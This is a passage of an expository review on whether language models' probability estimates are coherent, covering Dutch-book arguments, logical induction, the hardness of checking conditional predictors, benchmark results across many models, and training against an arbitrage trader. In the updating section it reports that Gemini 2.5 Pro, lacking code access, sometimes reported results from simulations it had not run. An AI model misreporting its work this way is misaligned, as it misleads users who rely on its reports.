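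In longer loops, the conflict appears only at higher levels. Suppose 101 servers stand in a circle and the model is certain that each differs from the next. Any 100 of these statements can be true together, but not all 101, so only a check at level 101 finds the problem. The arbitrage profit is only 1/101, or about 0.01, although the changes needed to restore coherence still add up to 1.

A conflict that appears only at a high level can also be large. One example is a long list of random statements, each saying whether an odd or an even number of three chosen events will happen. With enough statements, no world makes much more than half of them true, yet the statements in any group that is small compared with the number of events can usually all be true together. A model that gave every statement a probability of 1 could pass at quite high levels and still have an arbitrage profit close to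 0.5. Passing at level k therefore puts no useful limit on how incoherent the whole set is.

The same gap affects tests of language models. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* derives exact conditions under which a model's answers about a pair of statements fit a joint distribution, but notes that passing for every pair does not show that a single distribution fits all the answers. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, describe the equivalent problem for plain claims collected from documents and generated reasoning, where every pair may be compatible even though the collection as a whole is contradictory.

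### Logical induction

The main positive theory limits the bettor's computing time instead of the number of questions. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities day by day while a separate process slowly lists theorems. The statements include claims about the results of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities.

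The probabilities serve as prices, and any trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time may buy and sell. A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a method of setting prices that no such trader exploits. The algorithm does this by adding more traders each day, limiting their budgets and merging them into one trader. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing that day, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change.

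A simple example shows how this leads towards coherence. Suppose the prices of a statement and its negation added up to less than 0.9 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy both tickets on each of those days, gain at least 0.1 each time and make unlimited profits. Since no trader can do this, the sum falls below 0.9 on only finitely many days, and the same reasoning works for any other gap. Garrabrant and colleagues use arguments like this to show that every price converges and that the limiting prices are coherent.

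Suppose an efficient program lists theorems whose proofs get longer and longer. If a logical inductor's prices for these theorems stayed well below 1, a trader could keep buying them and collect when the proofs arrived. The inductor therefore learns to give them probabilities close to 1 roughly when the program lists them, long before anyone has proved them. This is a reasonable substitute for logical omniscience because it requires the inductor to learn patterns that efficient methods can exploit, not to know every consequence at once.

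However, none of this limits how incoherent the prices can be on a particular day. A trader that makes a huge profit once and then stops has not exploited the prices, because its gains do not keep growing. Someone could replace all the prices for the first billion days with 0.5, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. There is also no general way to calculate when prices will be close to their final values, because that would make the final values computable, which Gödel's theorem rules out for arithmetic. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, so the theory describes a sensible ideal but does not give a tolerance for an existing model.

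### Verifying many conditional probabilities

An evaluator may have to judge a predictor that can answer an enormous range of conditional questions, not just a written list of answers. Situational Intelligence's *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026) asks whether such a predictor's answers are consistent with one another and whether someone can verify this in polynomial time. Its motivation is AI safety approaches that rely on a predictor's honesty about unwanted events. Existing results suggest that the answer depends on whether the evaluator has a list or a program, and on who helps the evaluator.

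With a written list, a helper can prove coherence by supplying a distribution, as explained above. The same kind of proof works for approximate coherence, because the evaluator only has to confirm that each answer is within the tolerance of the distribution's probability. The proof can also be short. For a million unconditional questions and a tolerance of 0.05, about 2,900 equally weighted worlds are enough, because a random sample of that size can closely match all million probabilities at once. Finding those worlds may still be infeasible.

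Emerson studies a predictor made of two programs, one giving the probability of x given y and the other the probability of y given x, where x and y are each long lists of yes-or-no facts. The programs are arithmetic circuits, which can imitate many neural networks. The problem is to decide whether any joint distribution fits both programs.

In the barometer example, the model gives rain a probability of 0.9 after the barometer falls and 0.5 after it rises, so the odds of rain are 9 times as high after a fall. Suppose it also gives a fall a probability of 0.6 on rainy days and 0.2 on dry ones, so the odds of a fall are only 6 times as high on rainy days. These answers are incompatible because the two ratios must be equal under any single probability distribution.

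If all the probabilities are above zero, two conditional programs are compatible exactly when every comparison of this kind succeeds, so one failed comparison is always enough to prove inconsistency. But with 20 yes-or-no facts on each side, there are about 1.1 trillion independent comparisons, and Emerson proves that the problem is co-NP-complete, meaning as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true in every case. A consistent predictor given as a program may therefore have no short proof of consistency, whereas a coherent written list of probabilities always has a short proof of coherence.

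To show the hardness, Emerson builds a predictor whose answers are uniform unless a chosen formula is false for some x. For each such x, the predictor gives one value of y twice the probability of the others. The programs are compatible only if the formula is true for every x, so a single false case among 2ⁿ makes them incompatible. A check on randomly chosen cases would almost certainly miss that case.

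This construction depends on requiring exact consistency. With 20 facts on each side, all of the predictor's answers lie within one millionth of uniform answers, which are compatible. An evaluator that tolerates differences of 0.0001 in probability would accept the predictor, correctly by that measure. One that limits ratios would reject it, because one probability is twice as large as its neighbors. Emerson's theorem does not settle how hard the approximate version of the problem is, and the answer may depend on how the evaluator measures distance.

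Zero probabilities make exact checking harder still. In one of Emerson's examples, x and y each have three values, and only six of the nine combinations are possible. The conditional probabilities determine how likely each possible combination must be relative to the next, and following them around all six and back to the start implies that the first combination is one eighth as likely as itself. Yet every four-way comparison passes, because each contains a zero on both sides. When programs compute the conditional probabilities, such loops can be exponentially long, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

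A powerful but untrusted helper can get around this in principle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited time questions a prover with unlimited computing power and accepts a false claim only with small probability. By a classic theorem, every problem in PSPACE has such a proof, so a prover could convince a polynomial-time verifier that Emerson's two programs are compatible. But the prover may have to do an impossible amount of work. The paper concentrates on doubly efficient proofs, in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier even less. These proofs cannot cover a PSPACE-complete problem unless polynomial-time computers can already solve it.

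Interactive proofs can also include a tolerance. In *Interactive Proofs for Distribution Testing with Conditional Oracles* (2026), the verifier should accept a distribution that has a claimed property and reject one that is more than a distance τ from having it. The verifier can draw samples restricted to two chosen outcomes, which greatly reduces the number of samples it needs. But the protocol does not solve the evaluator's problem as it stands, because it assumes that a single distribution exists, which is what a coherence check has to establish.

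Emerson concludes that models of many variables face a trade-off between speed, flexibility and coherence, so a model that is both fast and flexible should be expected to be incoherent somewhere. Restricted circuits can be fast and coherent, but they cannot represent everything a neural network can. Building the joint distribution first guarantees coherence, but assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, some compatible conditional programs have a joint distribution that no reasonably small circuit can express.

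### Whether ordinary questions run into these limits

Worst-case results describe the hardest possible questions, so they may reveal little about the questions models are actually given. Logic solvers routinely handle large practical problems even though the general problem is NP-complete. He and colleagues similarly find that repairing a contradictory set of claims can require exponentially many queries in the worst case, while their practical method needs only a modest polynomial number.

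Evidence from current models supports this reply, though it doesn't excuse their incoherence. Potash asked seven leading models for a probability directly, and then for the probabilities needed to calculate it by the law of total probability. One item concerns whether a textile plant will close and whether a newspaper that reported on it is careful. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258, and the plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is not. The direct answer should therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The set has only five questions, and a pocket calculator can check the answers, so incoherence here cannot come from the difficulty of checking exponentially many worlds.

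The models were much more consistent when fault-diagnosis items stated rates as numbers than when they used words such as "usually". The average gap between the models' direct and rebuilt answers was at most 0.006 in log-odds with numbers, but ranged from 0.044 to 0.275 with words. The logical structure was the same, which suggests that the models had trouble turning words into consistent numbers, although there were only five numerical items of this type. Difficulty of inference may also play some part, because some models had average gaps above 0.2 on items that linked several claims and sources, even when all the rates were given as numbers.

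Potash found no sign that longer reasoning made models more coherent. The two most coherent models used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while the one that used the most, about 16,900, ranked third. Because these models differ in many other ways, he also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that drew more reasoning produced neither more nor less coherent answers, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. Potash didn't control the length of the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show what forcing a model to reason longer would do. Still, much of the incoherence observed so far probably has causes other than too little time to calculate, including the way models are trained.

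The reply is weaker when someone chooses the questions to cause trouble, or when the questions concern security. Modern encryption relies on problems that are hard in typical random cases as well as in the worst ones. Suppose a model receives a 600-digit number that is the product of two secret primes and has to give the probability that the second-to-last digit of the smaller prime is even. As long as factoring such numbers is infeasible, 0.5 is a sensible answer. But the 600-digit number already determines that digit, so a coherent answer must be 0 or 1, and the arbitrage profit is 0.5, though only a bettor who knows the factors could collect it.

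## How coherent current models are

Most tests of language models check rules that need only simple arithmetic. As Potash recounts, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found in 2024 that the models of the time broke even the simplest of these rules, such as those for negations and conjunctions. Filbry, Melo and Gal note in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) that those tests used only toy settings with two events. In the 2026 studies, which use newer models and richer questions, typical errors range from a fraction of a percentage point to about 30 points, depending on the model, the questions and how the probabilities are elicited.

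### Questions asked in separate conversations

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a single stock on a single date between August and December 2025. They gave each model the stock's last 60 daily returns, without its name, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 combinations of one, two or three of them. They asked each question in a new session, as if it came from a different user.

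The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The largest change needed to restore coherence thus averaged about 0.2 percentage points for the first model and 20 for the second. Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a profit of 0.001 or more on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 or more on six, far above what rounding could produce. The other models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. Profits were clearly different in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, but accuracy scores were clearly different in only 32.

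The models did worse when questions linked two stocks or two days. On each date, Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about pairs of returns, such as whether both stocks would fall by more than one standard deviation. This raised the average profit by 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower the profit, so they also compared sets of equal size. In the linked sets, four joint probabilities had to add up to one of the single-stock probabilities. In the others, the joint questions covered different ranges, so the set never contained all the terms of such a sum. The profit was about 0.001 higher in the linked sets for two stocks, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison for two days. The logical links themselves therefore cause some of the incoherence.

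Small changes to the prompt had larger effects. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast, and most of them made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. The worst raised the profit about tenfold. The two most harmful notes were a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and a remark that the user felt optimistic about the stock. Mentioning a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% also measurably reduced coherence. A user's optimism might carry some information about the stock and so justify different probabilities, but no information justifies incoherent ones.

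Relevant information did not reliably improve coherence either. A list of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent, but instructions for turning those frequencies into a forecast made them much less coherent. Naming the company or adding a news headline also made the answers less coherent.

By contrast, incoherence almost disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt. Filbry and colleagues found a similar pattern with questions about future events, such as a film's score on a review site. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B on three rules: probabilities of exhaustive alternatives must add up to 1, a broader event must be at least as probable as a narrower one, and different descriptions of an event must get the same probability. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, a bettor could make a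 Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in one conversation, this fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a lasting representation shared across conversations. At least part of the improvement may have a simpler explanation. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model given all the alternatives together can make its numbers fit by simple arithmetic. After writing 0.7 for rain, for example, it can write 0.3 for no rain without separately estimating the chance of dry weather. Asking everything at once therefore produces consistent numbers, but it reveals little about how well the model's answers agree when the questions are asked separately.

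### Separating rewording noise from persistent incoherence

If a model's answers vary at random, they will usually be incoherent, and averaging several of them should help. Averaging helped GPT-OSS-120B only slightly, because 95% of its answers to the stock questions were identical in all five repetitions. But a model can give the same answer every time it sees a prompt and still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. Potash designed his test to separate the variation caused by rewording from incoherence that persists.

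He compared a model's direct answer with the answer rebuilt by the law of total probability, as in the example of the textile plant and the newspaper. He asked each question in a separate call. The questions covered the reliability of news sources, the diagnosis of faults, and claims with several linked parts. He adapted these claims from a fact-checking dataset and used invented names so that the models could not rely on memory. He measured the gap between the two answers in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 0.5.

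Potash put 60 of the items to the models in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". For example, one item might have gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 under the three wordings, and another might have gaps of −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The model's answer for the first item is higher than the rebuilt one under every wording, while the second item's gaps average zero. The variance across wordings is 0.01 for the first item and 0.09 for the second, so the average variance, σ², is 0.05. The rewording noise is its square root, about 0.22.

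An average of three noisy gaps still contains a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracts that from the squared averages:

persistent incoherence = √(average of (mean gap)² − σ²/3).

The mean gaps are 0.3 and 0, and their squares average 0.045. Subtracting 0.05/3 leaves 0.028, and the square root of that is the persistent incoherence, 0.17. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the estimate is set to zero. A model that is noisy but coherent on average therefore scores about zero.

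The table gives the seven models' results in log-odds, with 95% intervals for the persistent part. The average gap covers 90 items in the first wording only, so it includes both kinds of error.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent incoherence | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 |
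| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 |

The average gap is only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Each answer would need to change by even less to restore coherence, because the correction can be split between the direct and conditional answers.

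GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap and almost the same noise, but by these estimates, repeated questioning would help GLM more. Gemini's gaps scatter around values other than zero, so averaging its answers would leave much of the inconsistency. With only 83 comparisons, the two models' intervals overlap widely, so this difference is uncertain. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and far off on a few. Its persistent figure exceeds its average gap because squaring gives large errors more weight.

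A fixed correction would not remove the persistent incoherence. Haiku's direct answers were on average 0.14 above its rebuilt ones and Gemini's were 0.11 below, but for nearly every model such average differences explain little of the persistent incoherence. Most of it varies from item to item, so a user of such a model cannot know in advance which way to adjust a new answer.

Whether the numbers were stated or had to be inferred mattered most on the claims with several linked parts. When the rates appeared only as words, Gemini's average gap rose from 0.17 to 0.64, Haiku's from 0.38 to 0.80 and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 0.01 to 0.16. DeepSeek may be an exception, because its estimated persistent incoherence was 0.36 with stated numbers and 0.19 with words, though both intervals are wide. Turning words into numbers is only part of the difficulty, since six of the seven models had gaps of 0.11 or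 less on the fault-diagnosis items, which also used words but had a single unknown cause. The largest errors came when a model had to infer several uncertain facts and combine them.

The same models almost always passed simpler checks. The probabilities they gave to the possible states of an unknown fact typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. All seven models would therefore have appeared nearly coherent on a test limited to negations and lists of alternatives.

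### The decision model Jev

Some systems return probabilities directly instead of writing them. Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, takes a description of a situation and a question about it, and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Li and colleagues compared it with Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applied. In one set of items, for instance, the labels were that a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. That made nine questions per item, and the tenth was which label was right.

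The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Repeating identical requests showed that random variation would account for only about 0.013 of that. Qwen's sums differed from 1 by an average of 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities and 0.293 when Li and colleagues read them from its tokens. In the token readings, Qwen rejected both a label and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

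Jev was less coherent across all three labels together. Its three separate probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items, so a system that accepted every label above some threshold would accept too many. The errors in the negation pairs were larger when Jev was unsure. They averaged 0.142 when its probability for the label was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Sending all ten questions in one request made no difference, whereas grouping questions did in the stock-market study. This would be expected if Jev processes the questions in a request separately, but TypeSafe has not published how the model works.

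Several programmers audited Jev within days of its release. According to Li and colleagues, the largest audit, Jevify, used 4,749 families of related questions and found a guaranteed loss of 0.081 for Jev and 0.141 to 0.205 for open language models without special tuning. Another audit found negation errors of only 0.016 when Jev sorted texts by topic, no larger than the differences caused by rewording. Li and colleagues did not reword their questions as Potash did. Jev's answers differed by 0.060 on average between two descriptions of the same event, "not this label" and "one of the other two", so sensitivity to wording may explain much of its error on negations.

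### Sampled answers and internal probabilities

The method used to elicit a model's probabilities can hide incoherence as well as create it. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used their CoherenceBench checks to test three methods on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. In the first, the model wrote its confidence in an answer. In the second, it judged the answer true or false, and the researchers read the token probabilities. In the third, it answered the question 16 times, and its confidence in an answer was the share of attempts that gave it.

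For each factual question, researchers added up the model's written confidence in all the different answers it had produced. The total should be 1, but it differed from 1 by about 5 on average, because the model had given several incompatible answers and was almost certain of each when asked about it alone. The same written confidences had an average error of just 0.06 on the product rule for two-step questions, because numbers close to 1 satisfy that rule almost automatically. When confidence was instead measured as each answer's share of the sampled answers, the total was always 1, but the average error on the product rule was 0.257.

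Their best-known result concerns questions such as "Who is the mother of the film's director?" Supplying the director's name should make the question easier, yet the model's confidence in its most frequent answer fell in 31% of cases. This figure probably overstates the incoherence. A model may be sure of the wrong director and know who that person's mother is, so it may reasonably become less confident when it learns who the real director was. Confidence was also measured as the share of 16 samples that gave the answer, which fluctuates by chance and may not match the model's degree of belief, and the 31% includes drops of any size.

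*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* reports probe results for 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025 in the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. For each statement, a probe estimated the probabilities that it was true, false or neither, with "neither" reserved for statements about invented things, such as a city that does not exist. The researchers then probed sentences of the form "Given x, P" and checked whether a single joint distribution could produce the estimates for x, P and the combined sentence.

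In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent. But the typical distance to the nearest coherent probabilities was small: 1.5 percentage points per probability for the locations of cities, 5.2 for medical treatments and 6.2 for definitions of words. The low pass rate doesn't imply large departures from coherence, because the conditions leave only a narrow range when a model is confident, and a small measurement error can break them. Part of the distance may also come from the probes, since a simpler type of probe gave larger departures from coherence on the same models.

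### Stated probabilities and actions

A model's stated probabilities can be coherent and still predict its decisions poorly. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether they would diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks involving heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants.

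Yamin and colleagues' main test works without knowing how the model values different outcomes. Suppose a model gives two patients the same probability of heart disease, 0.3, but one is ill and the other is healthy. If the model tends to diagnose the ill patient more often, its decisions must draw on information that its stated probabilities omit. The researchers found this pattern in all 16 combinations of model and task. In several combinations, knowing the true diagnosis improved their predictions of the model's action by less than 1%, but for DeepSeek R1 on the fever task it improved them by 23%.

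The models mostly passed a weaker test, which checks whether a positive diagnosis becomes more likely as the stated probability rises. GPT-5 with high reasoning showed no significant violations on any task. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that one number can predict most of a capable model's replies about a case.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities follow the law of total probability, and no model was consistently the most coherent. The models whose actions best matched their probabilities did not reliably do better on this test, so passing one kind of test gives little assurance of passing the other.

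Older models showed larger conflicts when they bet on real events. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed the models a market price and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.3 when the market gives it 0.5 should bet against it. The models chose the side that matched their stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases. A model could reasonably move its estimate towards the market's after seeing the price, which would justify a smaller bet but not a bet on the other side.

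### Updating on new evidence

Pal and colleagues also tested how models update their probabilities, using records of patients who might have diabetes. They showed a model part of a record and asked for the probability of diabetes, then showed it the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be if the patient had diabetes and if the patient did not, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second answer should have been. The average difference between the calculated and actual answers reached about 30% for the worst model. These models had to answer with a single character, so they could not work through the calculation in writing.

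Filbry and colleagues found that this matters a great deal. They tested internal consistency by having a model play Twenty Questions about animals, then comparing its final probabilities with those that Bayes' theorem implied from its own judgments about how well each animal fitted each answer. They tested whether the model calculates correctly with ProteinWorld, in which it had to identify an invented type of protein from experiments whose probabilities they supplied.

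Without reasoning, five open models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-35B, failed at both. By the end of a game, they assigned the right answer a probability at least 0.3 lower on average than an ideal Bayesian player's. With reasoning, the three newer ones improved greatly, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent over up to ten questions. On the simpler version of ProteinWorld, their probabilities were almost exact.

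A harder version had no formula for the answer and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for one, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a simulation and came close to the right probabilities. A system that can reason and use tools may therefore update far better than its immediate answers suggest, at least when the prompt contains all the relevant probabilities.

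A model's probabilities can also be incoherent over time when it receives no outside evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. If the model's probabilities were coherent over time, each new answer could change them, but their average over many runs would stay the same. Instead, the average drifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Sampling five answers in separate runs and placing them in the prompt removed most of the drift.

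Earlier researchers found a conflict with Bayesian updating in artificial tasks, but Kim and colleagues argue that it may be mostly temporary in ordinary question answering. They acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for coherence over time but does not prove it, because individual runs could still move in predictable ways. Most users also ask a question only once, so they would get an answer from before the probabilities settle.

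### Whether stronger models are more coherent

Potash's results suggest that stronger models are more coherent. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic came first. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, came last, and its average gap was three times that of Claude Opus 5.5. Imran and colleagues found a similar trend in how pre-trained models update, with larger models following Bayes' theorem more closely.

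The stock-market study does not fit this pattern as easily. Its most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, was released by OpenAI in August 2025 and scored better on coherence than later, more capable models such as Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. More coherent models were usually also more accurate, but only at forecasting stock returns from past returns, which is a narrow measure of capability. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings and did not check whether the ranking would hold under a different prompt. It might not, given how much a remark about a phone battery can matter.

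A model's size alone is a poor predictor of its coherence. Matta and colleagues compared nine more models and found no clear relation between size and most of their coherence measures. They describe smaller models as more sensitive to rewording across the nine, but report the opposite within the Llama-3 family. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5 was not consistently more coherent than Llama-4 Scout, a much weaker model, although GPT-5 with high reasoning gave the most stable answers when they changed the prompt.

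Reasoning greatly improved updating in Filbry and colleagues' tests, whereas Potash found that neither the models nor the wordings that produced more reasoning were more coherent. These findings may be compatible, because Filbry and colleagues compared reasoning with none, while all seven of Potash's models could reason before answering. Some written reasoning may be enough for the arithmetic, and more may add little. Matta and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they told Llama-3-8B to think step by step, its average error on the product rule fell from 0.244 to 0.144, but its sensitivity to rewording barely changed. Reasoning can correct a calculation within one conversation but cannot ensure that the model starts from the same estimates in another.

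The studies disagree most about how well models follow simple rules. Potash's models nearly always gave probabilities that added up to 1, while Qwen3.8-27B often missed by a wide margin and all three of Filbry and colleagues' models frequently failed across conversations. Three differences in design probably explain most of this. Potash's prompts contained all the evidence needed for an answer, whereas the forecasting questions required the models to supply their own. Li and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning, and Filbry and colleagues counted how often a Dutch book existed, which gave small discrepancies the same weight as large ones.

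The best current models appear coherent to within one or two percentage points on average when a question is self-contained and they can reason about it. This evidence comes mainly from one study of 95 items, and errors on some individual questions are much larger. For open-ended forecasts in separate conversations, the figures vary too much with the prompt to support a single estimate. Most studies did not ask each question in several wordings, so it is unclear how much of the incoherence they found would remain after averaging across wordings.

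## How training creates inconsistency and how it can reduce it

Some incoherence comes from what training rewards. A language model first learns to predict the next word of existing texts. Each word adds a penalty, which is larger when the model gave that word a lower probability, and training tries to minimize the total, called the loss. The loss does not compare the model's answers to the same question in different texts, so it does not penalize disagreement between them.

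### The two-author theorem

Dragonevskiy proves that even a perfect next-word predictor can be incoherent for this reason. Suppose two authors wrote equal numbers of the training texts, and one always asserts a statement that the other always denies. The first author writes formally 70% of the time and casually otherwise, and the second does the reverse. The correlation between style and author is then 0.4.

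By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a formal text comes from the first author is

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

The best predictor therefore gives the statement a probability of 0.7 in a formal text and 0.3 in a casual one. A bettor can sell the model a ticket on the statement at 0.70 in the formal style and buy one back at 0.30 in the casual style. The tickets' payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.40 whether or not the statement is true. In general, this profit equals the correlation between style and author. The arbitrage profit limits the total to one ticket, so it is half as large, or 0.20 here.

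The predictor's answers are coherent within each style, because the probabilities of the statement and its negation sum to 1 (0.7 and 0.3 in formal texts, 0.3 and 0.7 in casual ones). More data or a larger model would not close the gap between styles, since the predictions are already as good as they can be. Requiring the same answer in both styles would increase the loss. The best single answer is 0.5, which has an average loss of 0.693 on the statement, compared with 0.611 for the incoherent predictor.

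The predictor may not be making a mistake when it assigns different probabilities to different wordings of a statement. Style is evidence about who wrote a training text, and a rational predictor should use it. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that the people who later question the model choose the style themselves. Whether they write formally or casually has no bearing on whether the statement is true. The model therefore needs to give equal probabilities only to wordings that the people deploying it regard as equivalent, and next-word prediction gives it no information about which wordings those are.

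The reply is convincing for a system that people consult about the world. The figure of 0.7 is the correct probability that a formal text asserts the statement, but users want the probability that the statement is true. However, the theorem does not show how much of the incoherence in today's models has this cause. Chat models receive further training after next-word prediction, and the theorem does not explain why a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation fail to sum to 1 even when both questions are in the same style. Dragonevskiy attributes those failures to limits on what networks can represent.

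Dragonevskiy also asked four small open models about the same statements in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The average profit from betting on the difference ranged from 0.021 to 0.151, equivalent to differences of about 4 to 30 percentage points. The theorem would predict this gap, but Dragonevskiy noticed it only after the planned measure had found little incoherence, so it does not count as a test. For Qwen2.5-7B, inconsistency across negations and rewordings was concentrated in a few subjects. Bets on it earned almost nothing for questions about capital cities, but a median of 0.43, out of a maximum of 0.5, for which of two mountains is higher and 0.48 for which of two rivers is longer.

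### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy addresses this by adding the missing comparison to the loss. During training, a trader looks for profitable bets against the model's answers, and the loss rises with the profit the trader can guarantee. The first experiment used two kinds of bet. If the model assigns probability p to a statement and q to its negation, the profit per unit staked is |p + q − 1|/2. If it assigns the statement probability p in one format and r in the other, the profit is |p − r|/2.

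Dragonevskiy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to judge simple facts, in four runs with the trader and four without. On new statements, training with the trader cut the median profit on negations from 0.331 to 0.003. But two of the four runs with the trader fell to chance level on questions that required chaining comparisons, such as deducing that A is taller than C when A is taller than B and B is taller than C. Average accuracy on facts was 79% with the trader and 86% without, which broke a limit Dragonevskiy had set beforehand. Dragonevskiy calls the experiments preregistered, but the criteria were in dated files kept with the project, not in an external registry.

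These runs collapsed because a model can avoid the penalty without giving accurate probabilities. If it answers 0.5 to every question, the probabilities of each statement and its negation add up to 1 and the two formats agree. It can also give answers close to 0 or 1 that are consistent with one another but unrelated to the truth. Dragonevskiy saw both kinds of collapse.

The next version added a penalty for being wrong. If t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, the loss is

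task loss + 0.3 × trader's profit + 0.5 × (p − t)².

An answer of 0.5 now adds 0.125 to the loss whether the statement is true or false. Dragonevskiy left statements about invented things out of the last term, because 0.5 is an honest answer to them. This version met all the criteria set in advance, but it barely met the one for stability, with eight of ten runs avoiding collapse. Average accuracy on facts was 85%, compared with 83% without the two penalties.

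A later experiment removed the trader but kept the squared-error term, which shows how much each part contributed:

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Median profit on negations | Average profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and squared error | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, squared error and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The squared-error term alone more than halved the profit on negations, because it trains the model to treat the negation of a true statement as false. It had no effect on the disagreement between formats, so the improvement there came from the trader. With the trader, the average profit between formats was still 0.041, which means that answers to the same question differed by about 8 percentage points.

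The method was less stable on a larger model. In four runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the trader penalty removed nearly all the measured profit on negations, but one run collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts and another narrowly missed the stability criterion. Dragonevskiy then tried a weaker trader penalty in two runs and a stronger squared-error term in two others, and none of the four collapsed. These results suggest that the two terms must be rebalanced for each model size, though four runs are too few to establish this.

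In all these experiments, Dragonevskiy specified the bets by hand. For ordinary text, a trader would have to find its own bets, so another experiment replaced the hand-specified trader with a small neural network that divided its budget among four genuine bets and four worthless ones. A worthless bet might pair a statement with the negation of an unrelated statement. The network's inputs were the prices and surface features, such as how many words the statements shared, but not which bets were genuine. The share of its budget on genuine bets rose from about half to 75%. The model trained against this network became about as coherent as with the hand-specified trader, but its accuracy on chained comparisons averaged only 74%.

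### Low incoherence through near-certainty

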